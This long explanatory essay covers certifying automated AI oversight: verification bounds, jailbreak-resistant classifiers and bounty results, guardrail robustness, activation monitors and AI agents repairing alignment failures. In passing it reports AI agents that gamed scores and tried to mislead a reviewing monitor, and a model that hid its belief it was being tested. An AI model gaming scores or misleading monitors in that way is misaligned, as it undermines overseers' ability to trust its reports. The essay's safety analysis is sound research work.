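# Certifying human-readable AI oversight against worst-case inputs

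## What a certificate promises and what a person can read

Automated oversight is the use of AI systems or algorithms, in place of people, to judge, filter, train or correct another AI system. It has spread because AI systems now produce far more text and code than people can check. Anyone who relies on such an overseer may want people to be able to understand it, and may also want a mathematical guarantee that it will work even on inputs chosen to defeat it. It is unclear whether one overseer can offer both. The answer depends on exactly what a proof covers and which part of the system a person reads.

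A common kind of automated overseer is a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) that grades another model's answers. This judge receives a question, an answer and written grading instructions, and returns a verdict, which may be "acceptable" or "not acceptable", or a mark from one to six. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) similarly defines the method as a powerful model plus judging instructions. Using a judge costs far less than human grading.

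AI judges' verdicts are also fragile. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) took answers that four judge models had to mark and changed them in ways that should not matter, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing. None of the four was reliable on every benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks with layout tests, the judges' average scores were lowest when only the layout changed. The exact rates mean little, because most benchmarks used only ten answers and the judges date from 2024 and 2025. Still, agreement with human graders on a small test set gives limited assurance that a judge will handle the next variation correctly. The same judge can even give different verdicts on an unchanged answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), an average of 11 repeat votes was needed for the majority to have a 95% probability of matching the 50-vote verdict.

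More testing reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If a judge agrees with careful human graders on ten thousand answers, we can estimate its error rate on answers from the same source. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive about 10^4699 different inputs of 1,000 tokens, and the test covered only ten thousand. Most of the others are gibberish and hardly matter in ordinary use, but they start to matter when something searches among them. Training can carry out this search even if nobody intends an attack. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 essay from the research group FAR.AI, argues that when a system learns from an AI overseer's feedback, exploiting the overseer's mistakes is part of the training objective.

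### Proof in place of sampling

Proving anything about an overseer requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what should be true of it. "The judge is fair" is too vague to be a specification. "Adding blank lines to an answer never changes its mark" would be precise enough if it also specified how many blank lines may be added and where.

A certificate is a checkable argument that a stated property P holds for every member x of a stated set S, including members nobody has tried. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard version for a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes. Let f(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The certificate must show that f(x) ≥ 0 for every rival and every x in S. A verifier, the program that looks for such an argument, can return true, false or unknown.

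A verifier is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Szász and colleagues observe that a search for failures becomes a complete verifier if it passes every system on which it finds none. Testing of this kind is complete because it passes every faultless system, but unsound because it also passes faulty systems whose faults the search missed.

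Most practical verifiers compute a bound, which may be tight (close to the true value) or loose. Suppose a filter blocks any answer whose harm score exceeds 0.5, and no rewording of a certain harmless answer can score above 0.42. A verifier that computes an upper bound of 0.45 can certify that the filter will never block the answer, however its author rewords it. An upper bound of 0.7 is also correct, but it is too loose to certify this. A bound of 1, the top of the scale, is vacuous because it is true of every filter.

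The slack comes from shortcuts that discard information. For example, a verifier that records only that x lies between 0 and 1 will bound x − x between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. In a large network, a verifier can lose information this way millions of times. *FAME* (2026) calls the result a "don't know" state, and *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) reports that the methods requiring less computation give bounds too loose to use on larger models. Complete methods avoid the slack, but *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that, for one common type of network, the computation they need can grow exponentially.

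Soundness also depends on whether the proof is about the mathematical model or the running program. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses rounded numbers, so the order of operations can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly. For these networks, every verifier they tested gave proofs that were correct for the mathematical model but did not hold for the running program.

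A probabilistic certificate gives a weaker guarantee, one that holds except with a stated small probability or under a stated probability model. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from a classical example. A language model picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many answers. If n answers to a fixed prompt are all harmless, then with confidence 1 − α, the true probability of a harmful answer is at most 1 − (α/2)^(1/n). A thousand harmless answers give a bound of about 0.53% at 99% confidence. This guarantee covers only that prompt with fixed settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks words. When Nazeri and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, a prompt that had produced no harmful answers produced four.

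### Worst case over which set

The worst case is the least favourable input in the set S, so a worst-case guarantee has no definite meaning until researchers specify S. Guarantees for different sets can differ greatly, even if all are called worst-case.

In the most familiar version, S contains the inputs near a given one. For an image x\*, these are all images x with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε, such as those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than one part in a hundred. Such a certificate protects against an attacker who makes tiny alterations but not against one who submits a different picture, and each new image needs its own certificate.

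Taking S to be all inputs removes that gap but makes the computation much harder. For a general language model, the property also becomes much harder to specify, because it has to make sense for every string of text.

When two parties interact, the adversary is a strategy, meaning a rule for choosing each move based on the moves before it. Theorists who study debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, prove guarantees that hold against every dishonest opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws attention to the human's part in these proofs. Earlier analyses treat human judgments as the definition of what is correct. If the human is instead a checker who can make mistakes, a guarantee against every opponent still depends on assumed limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Each application has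 to supply both limits.

An attacker can also act before the system exists, by altering the examples from which a network learns. This is called data poisoning. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) define S as the set of all datasets that an attacker could make by changing up to n examples. Each member of S therefore represents a whole training run and the network it produces. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, note that most earlier certificates assumed an attacker who tampers once, before training begins. A model that learns continuously from its users' feedback faces attackers who can watch and adapt. They can do far more damage, and a certificate against one-time tampering may not hold against them. Sosnin and colleagues include adaptive attackers in S by assuming that the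 attacker has full knowledge of the training run.

Worst-case analysis is also useful when there is no attacker. Mechanistic interpretability tries to infer the algorithm a network computes from its weights and activations, and it usually leaves a remainder that nobody can explain. Researchers can still prove something about the network by assuming that the remainder does as much harm as its size allows. Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 0.3. If the remainder can change that lead by at most 0.1, the right answer is certain to win. If the remainder can change it by 2, the right answer might lose, so even a convincing explanation of the rest guarantees nothing about the result.

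### Four things a person might read

"Understandable" is as loose a word as "worst case". For example, a filter that blocks requests for help with building weapons may enforce a rule written in a page of plain English. A citizen or a regulator can read that page and object to it, but they can't tell from it whether the filter follows the rule.

The statement of a certificate for the same filter might be that no change of up to five characters can turn a blocked request into an allowed one. Someone who understands that statement knows what the proof covers and can see that it has little to do with weapons. The filter's mechanism is separate from this statement. It consists of which features of a request the network detects and how it combines them into a score. A researcher's account of the mechanism can be clear and persuasive but still wrong.

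The proof is the reason the statement is true. The two differ most when a machine does the proving. One widespread technique, branch and bound, splits S into pieces, splits the difficult pieces again, and stops once a fast, sound method has settled every piece. The statement fits on one line, but the proof is the complete list of pieces with a bound for each, and it may run to millions of entries that nobody will read. Nobody needs to read them if a trustworthy program can check them, but the reader then has to trust that program. Szász and colleagues cite earlier work in which shortcuts inside a solver broke soundness. An unreadable proof also teaches little, because it establishes that one network has the property without giving a reason that a person could apply to the next network.

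### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that worst-case guarantees for advanced AI might be achievable. Good average performance is not enough, because a powerful system that fails could quickly do irreversible damage. Christiano thought the difficulty of improving on average-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built by familiar methods might prove impossible. He was still hopeful because he distinguished between two kinds of failure.

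In a benign failure, a system meets a situation it cannot handle and behaves erratically or as an attacker wishes. In a malign failure, it still behaves competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. Christiano held that people need not eliminate benign failures in the worst case and probably cannot. Malign failures seemed to him less likely to arise and possibly avoidable altogether. The system would then only have to avoid doing anything a smarter overseer would recognise as a malign failure, rather than avoid every mistake. Christiano conceded that the distinction can blur. A system that works hard to satisfy a slightly wrong guess about human preferences has made an honest error but still ends up working against people. He hoped that building systems to accept correction would sharpen the distinction, but called that hope highly speculative.

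One of several routes Christiano described is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe and developers train the first system on whatever turns up. Failures may become exponentially harder to find. If finding the Nth takes 2^N seconds, a day of searching reaches the sixteenth and a year only the twenty-fourth, while the deployed system will face inputs for longer than the developers searched. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried this route in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, published in 2022, on a filter meant to stop a text generator from describing injuries. People used a software tool to help them find failures, and the filter was trained on the results. The researchers later suspected that much of the apparent gain came from the filter learning to recognise features specific to those attacks. *Relaxed adversarial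 training for inner alignment*, a follow-up by a researcher whom Christiano mentored, keeps the aim of acceptable behaviour on every input, as a standard separate from good average performance.

Interpretability, which Christiano called transparency, rests on the argument that malign failure must use machinery that already runs during training, where people can look for it. Malign failure takes intelligence, and training makes a network intelligent only by rewarding what it does on the training data. A part of the network that never does anything on that data therefore cannot have become intelligent. But if developers keep removing the failures they can see, the remaining ones may be hidden from them.

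Verification faces two obstacles, the computation it requires and the specification it needs. The second at first looked unfixable to Christiano, but the post offered three ways around it. Developers could use a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification for a fast system. They could build up trusted overseers in stages, verifying each against the one before. Or they could do without a written specification, widen the range of attacks until it is easy to show that none succeeds, and have a catastrophe-checker judge the widened attacks. Christiano considered none of the three satisfactory alone.

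In the comments, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, called specification a deal-breaker unless other methods supplement verification, because people cannot write down a good specification of what they want. Shah allowed that passing a guarantee from one model to the next might work in theory, but said verifiers need fast and unlimited access to the specification, and an overseer is slow to consult. The reply was that a specification somewhat slower than the model should make verification only somewhat slower. Shah answered that verification would have to consult the specification orders of magnitude more often than training does, then accepted that there are exceptions, such as when the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn.

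That exchange addresses the resources required, but not the harder half of the objection, which is that somebody still has to trust the first model of the overseer. Christiano suggested starting with a narrow range of questions or with weaker models, which is a plan for finding a specification but does not yet provide one. Present-day work has the same gap. Nazeri and colleagues define "harmful" as whatever an oracle labels harmful, and the oracle can be a list of banned words, a human moderator or another neural network. If the oracle is a network, the certificate is only as reliable as that network's labels.

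Others doubt the whole approach. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano later founded, now plans to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

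### Four questions for every case

Proposals for certified oversight differ in so many ways at once that comparing them takes a fixed set of questions:

1. What property does the guarantee cover, and how tight is the bound?
2. Over which set does it hold?
3. How much computing does it take? Researchers often count this in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic in a calculation.
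4. What can a person read: the rule, the statement, the mechanism or the proof?

The data-poisoning work of Sosnin and colleagues illustrates what to expect from a certificate. It computes exactly the greatest damage that tampering can do to the trained model, by a measure fixed beforehand. The guarantee covers all datasets with up to n altered examples, for a single random seed and a single ordering of the data. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, and the exact results are for small linear models. A person can read the guarantee and inspect the most damaging dataset, which the method produces, but the argument that no other dataset does more damage remains internal to the solver.

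## Oversight written in plain language and tested without a certificate

Some automated overseers already in use have rules that anyone can read but no certificate. A well-documented example is the set of filters Anthropic built to stop people from using its Claude models to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These filters are guardrail classifiers, models that score prompts or answers for harm and block those above a threshold. The rules behind them are in plain English, and all the evidence that they work comes from testing.

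The filters are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every dangerous question in a field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need many detailed answers and could not tell which were wrong, so a jailbreak that worked only occasionally would be of little use.

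### From a list of rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In chemistry, for example, the list permits explaining high-school lessons and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The permitted kinds matter because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples tends to block too much.

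A language model without safety training then wrote questions covering the listed categories, along with harmless and harmful answers. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating and rewording them. They also had a model invent new jailbreak attempts, and they added a lot of ordinary harmless text. They trained two language models on this material. One scores the user's prompt, and the other scores Claude's answer token by token as Claude produces it, cutting it off if the score crosses a set threshold.

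If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain. But the list affects the classifier only through those examples. The model that writes them may misread a rule or overlook some cases, and training fits the examples imperfectly. Sharma and colleagues claim only that the constitution makes the classifiers' *intended* behaviour interpretable.

### What the testers found

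The 2025 prototype was hard to defeat but too strict to use. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. One apparent success came from a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, an error that a proof about the classifier alone would have missed.

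An improved version, covering only chemical weapons, was much more practical. Automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and less than 5% of the time with them. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. However, the human testers had attacked the prototype, not this version.

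After further testing exposed weaknesses in the two-classifier design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it in stages in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which scores each answer together with the prompt that led to it. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to pick out the suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first stage is a linear probe, which takes the activations that Claude already computes while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

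Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Ordinary training would therefore teach it to score the harmless opening of an exchange as harmful if the exchange later turned harmful. To avoid this, the researchers gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm. In use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the final score combines the two.

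Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
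|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would have exposed about four vulnerabilities, and at the two-stage system's rate about two, so finding only one could be partly luck. The questions and the bounty terms also changed between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own measurement of the older design gave 0.073%, so the like-for-like improvement is modest. These figures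 count all refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals can't be higher.

The discovery rate per query also depends on who is searching, so a low rate among human testers puts no limit on what a stronger searcher will find. None of the bounty hunters found a jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. Automated search has improved since. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty hunters together, and declared it met in October 2026.

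### When the prompts are new

A filter can also do badly on new prompts that took no prolonged search to find. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten publicly available guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from published collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly, compared with 91.0% of the public ones. The other models for which Young reports both figures also did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 45.6 percentage points.

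Part of this pattern comes from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in each set. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones, so a filter that lets nearly everything through will score better on the public set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. The mix of prompts does not explain Qwen3Guard's fall, because it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and only about a third of the harmful new ones.

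Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts, or others much like them, during training, but acknowledges that the test cannot prove this. The new prompts may have been harder, since they were written for the study in styles expected to succeed. There were only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way, far too small to explain a 57-point drop.

Judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise, as Young recommends, can also mislead. The model with the smallest drop, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, fell from 56.2% to 49.7%, close to chance on both sets, and it got about a third of the harmless prompts wrong. In 11.1% of cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the content it was supposed to block. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did the same in 13.6% of cases.

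Qwen3Guard scored 91.0% on public prompts, but that score is a poor predictor of how it will handle attackers' own prompts. This is one reason some researchers have begun to check guardrail classifiers formally.

### AI agents that repair other models

Automated oversight can also mean correcting a model through training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could devise the corrections themselves. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). The models being corrected were small, most with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

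For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor and received a score. It then shared the result for the other agents to build on. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, so any gain had to come from the method.

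The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

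The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains held. They also ran simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. Improvements from optimising against a single benchmark did not generalise.

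For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was partly due to luck because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer test of human guidance, 30 new runs started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own. The two groups did about equally well.

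An early trial on a much stronger model was also promising. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. The model trained on that data scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training.

Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. A second AI system compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that the paper misdescribed. People can therefore read how the agent proposed to repair the model, but not the mechanism by which training changes it.

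Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewing system. None of the 39 became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only what the monitor caught, and the monitor ran on the same Claude model as the agents.

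### Errors that reviewers approve

Three months earlier, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute had warned in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent tried to sabotage it. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which do not. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge, because reviewers will repeatedly approve the same kinds of error.

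Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI-written research could make such errors harder to spot. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, which reviewers wouldn't know to look for. There may be far more research than anyone can check carefully, and some of its arguments may be beyond human understanding.

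Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten studies each find that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and are all mistaken if it is, the chance is at least one in twenty. Shared assumptions are common in human research too, but AI agents also share weights and training data. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment the error might come to light only after developers had released a dangerous model.

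This argument is about future systems, and most of it has not been tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite current models that produce convincing false proofs or claim to have finished work they have not, but they say many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. Chen and colleagues' experiment does not refute the warning, because it covers different tasks. Its agents improved scores on benchmarks that people had chosen in advance, while Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with deciding whether such benchmarks measure what matters and whether all the evidence together justifies releasing a model.

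Chen and colleagues draw the same boundary and limit their claims to failures that existing tests can measure. The version on Anthropic's blog is bolder. It is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and describes the benchmarks as objective judges that replace fallible humans. That goes too far, because language models grade some of the benchmarks and are fallible too. People also had to decide that a high score would count as honesty or fairness, which is the kind of fuzzy judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Debate between AI systems is one proposed remedy for unreliable human approval, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing versions can handle evidence with shared weaknesses.

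### Monitors that put activations into words

The overseers described so far mostly work from what a model writes, or reduce its activations to a single score. A newer kind turns the activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation, which is a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

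Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with other methods. They needed to do so because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle learn wording that the second decodes accurately but a person misunderstands.

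Demand for such tools is growing because models' written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what they are doing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from the long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work to safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support Anthropic's production monitors, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly reports that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand well how effective they are or where they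 fail.

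## Proving that small changes to an input cannot change a verdict

The evidence for every overseer described so far comes from attacks that someone tried. For simpler networks, researchers can prove that no input near a given one changes the verdict. Most of this work is on images, and the methods differ mainly in how much computation they use to get a tight bound.

### Interval bounds and the cost of exactness

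The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Many networks alternate two operations: one adds up weighted inputs, and the other, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If the inputs lie within r of central values c, a layer with weights W and constants b produces outputs within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| means W with its minus signs dropped. ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint of a range with zero. Bounding a whole network this way takes about as much computation as running it twice. If the lower bound on the right class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score, the verdict cannot change.

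These interval bounds are often loose. For example, when x is between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals |x|, so it lies between 0 and 1. But each term can reach 1, so interval bounds give a range from 0 to 2, even though no value of x makes both terms large at once.

Splitting the range at zero solves the problem. The second term is always 0 when x is between 0 and 1, and the first term is always 0 when x is between −1 and 0, so the sum is at most 1 in both cases. But a network contains many ReLUs, and each one whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split. With n splits there can be 2^n cases, which is about 10^15 for 50 splits.

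There is probably no fast exact method that works for every network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones whose solutions are quick to check. Here the solution is a counterexample, which can be checked by running the network once. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that the problem remains NP-complete even for properties written as linear inequalities over a bounded range of inputs, and that it is undecidable for architectures able to run any program.

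Verifying a neural network can be hard because it can amount to solving a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the annual competition for verification programs, describes a benchmark of networks that encode random puzzles of this kind. Each input stands for a statement that is either true (1) or false (0), and the first output reaches 1 only if the whole formula is true. A second output rules out values in between, using expressions such as x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere between them. The first output can then reach 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows how to do that.

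### Splitting only where it helps

Real networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), starts with better bounds and splits only when it has to. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels the x's and gives an upper bound of exactly 1 on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), without splitting.

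The lines still don't match the ReLU exactly. At x = 0, the first line is at 1/2 while the ReLU is at 0, and such gaps build up over many layers. The program reduces them by adjusting the slopes of the lines. If the bound is still too loose, the program uses branch and bound, which splits a ReLU into its two cases and adds the condition for each case to the calculation. Settling one case also settles all the smaller cases inside it, and there can be an enormous number of them.

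Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2^300 (about 10^90) cases to check. Early verifiers took between seconds and days on the 186 standard verification problems, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186, with a limit of about two minutes for each problem.

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition overall, as it had the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Of the 3,373 questions in the main track, it proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182, leaving 209 unsettled. Its results on five of the benchmarks were as follows:

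| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
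| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its questions allowed only one pixel to change, which gives most of the ReLUs little chance to switch sign. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but every pixel could change by up to 1/255. Transformers also multiply uncertain quantities together, which makes them harder to bound. This is a problem for verifying language models, most of which are transformers with far more parameters. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so it may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also lost points for ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere.

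α,β-CROWN itself had one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, is largely the work of an AI system. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 questions without a single penalty. A clean record is still only test evidence that a verifier is sound. In the longer term, the organisers want to require verifiers to output proofs, which a separate program could check.

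Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One CIFAR-10 image classifier, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify the correct verdict for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks of this kind, 2,994 of 60,000 questions reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, which took about 35 days of computing in total.

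### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing produces a certificate without analyzing the network's internals. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier f into a new classifier g, which runs f on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common verdict. The noise added to each pixel is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

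Suppose f returns class A on at least a proportion p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then g will keep returning A for every input within this distance of the original:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. The distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

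The formula comes from the classifier most favourable to an attacker. Changing the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, so the attacker does best if all the copies that f gets wrong lie behind a flat boundary directly in the cloud's path. If a proportion p of the copies start on the near side, this boundary is σ Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original input, and the attacker has to move the input that far before half the copies are on the wrong side. For any other arrangement of the errors, the attacker has to move it at least as far.

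Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. If all n noisy copies get the same verdict, p is at least α^(1/n), except with probability α. With noise of σ = 0.5 and an error rate of α = 0.001, 100 matching verdicts imply that p is at least 0.933, which certifies a radius of about 0.75. With 10,000, p is at least 0.9993 and the radius is about 1.60. Taking 100 times as many samples therefore roughly doubles the radius, but another hundredfold increase, to a million, would raise it only to about 2.17. Stronger noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it makes the images harder to recognise, so p tends to fall.

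Cohen and colleagues certified the correct verdict for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had proved feasible on ImageNet. But the radius is small for a typical image given to such a classifier, which consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of 0.5 spread evenly across them alters each by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary digital image can record. An attacker could instead change a single number by 0.5, half its range.

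This argument is much easier to follow than a list of millions of cases, and it applies to a network of any size. But the guarantee is probabilistic and covers only g, so anyone using it must run f many times on every input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later versions that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

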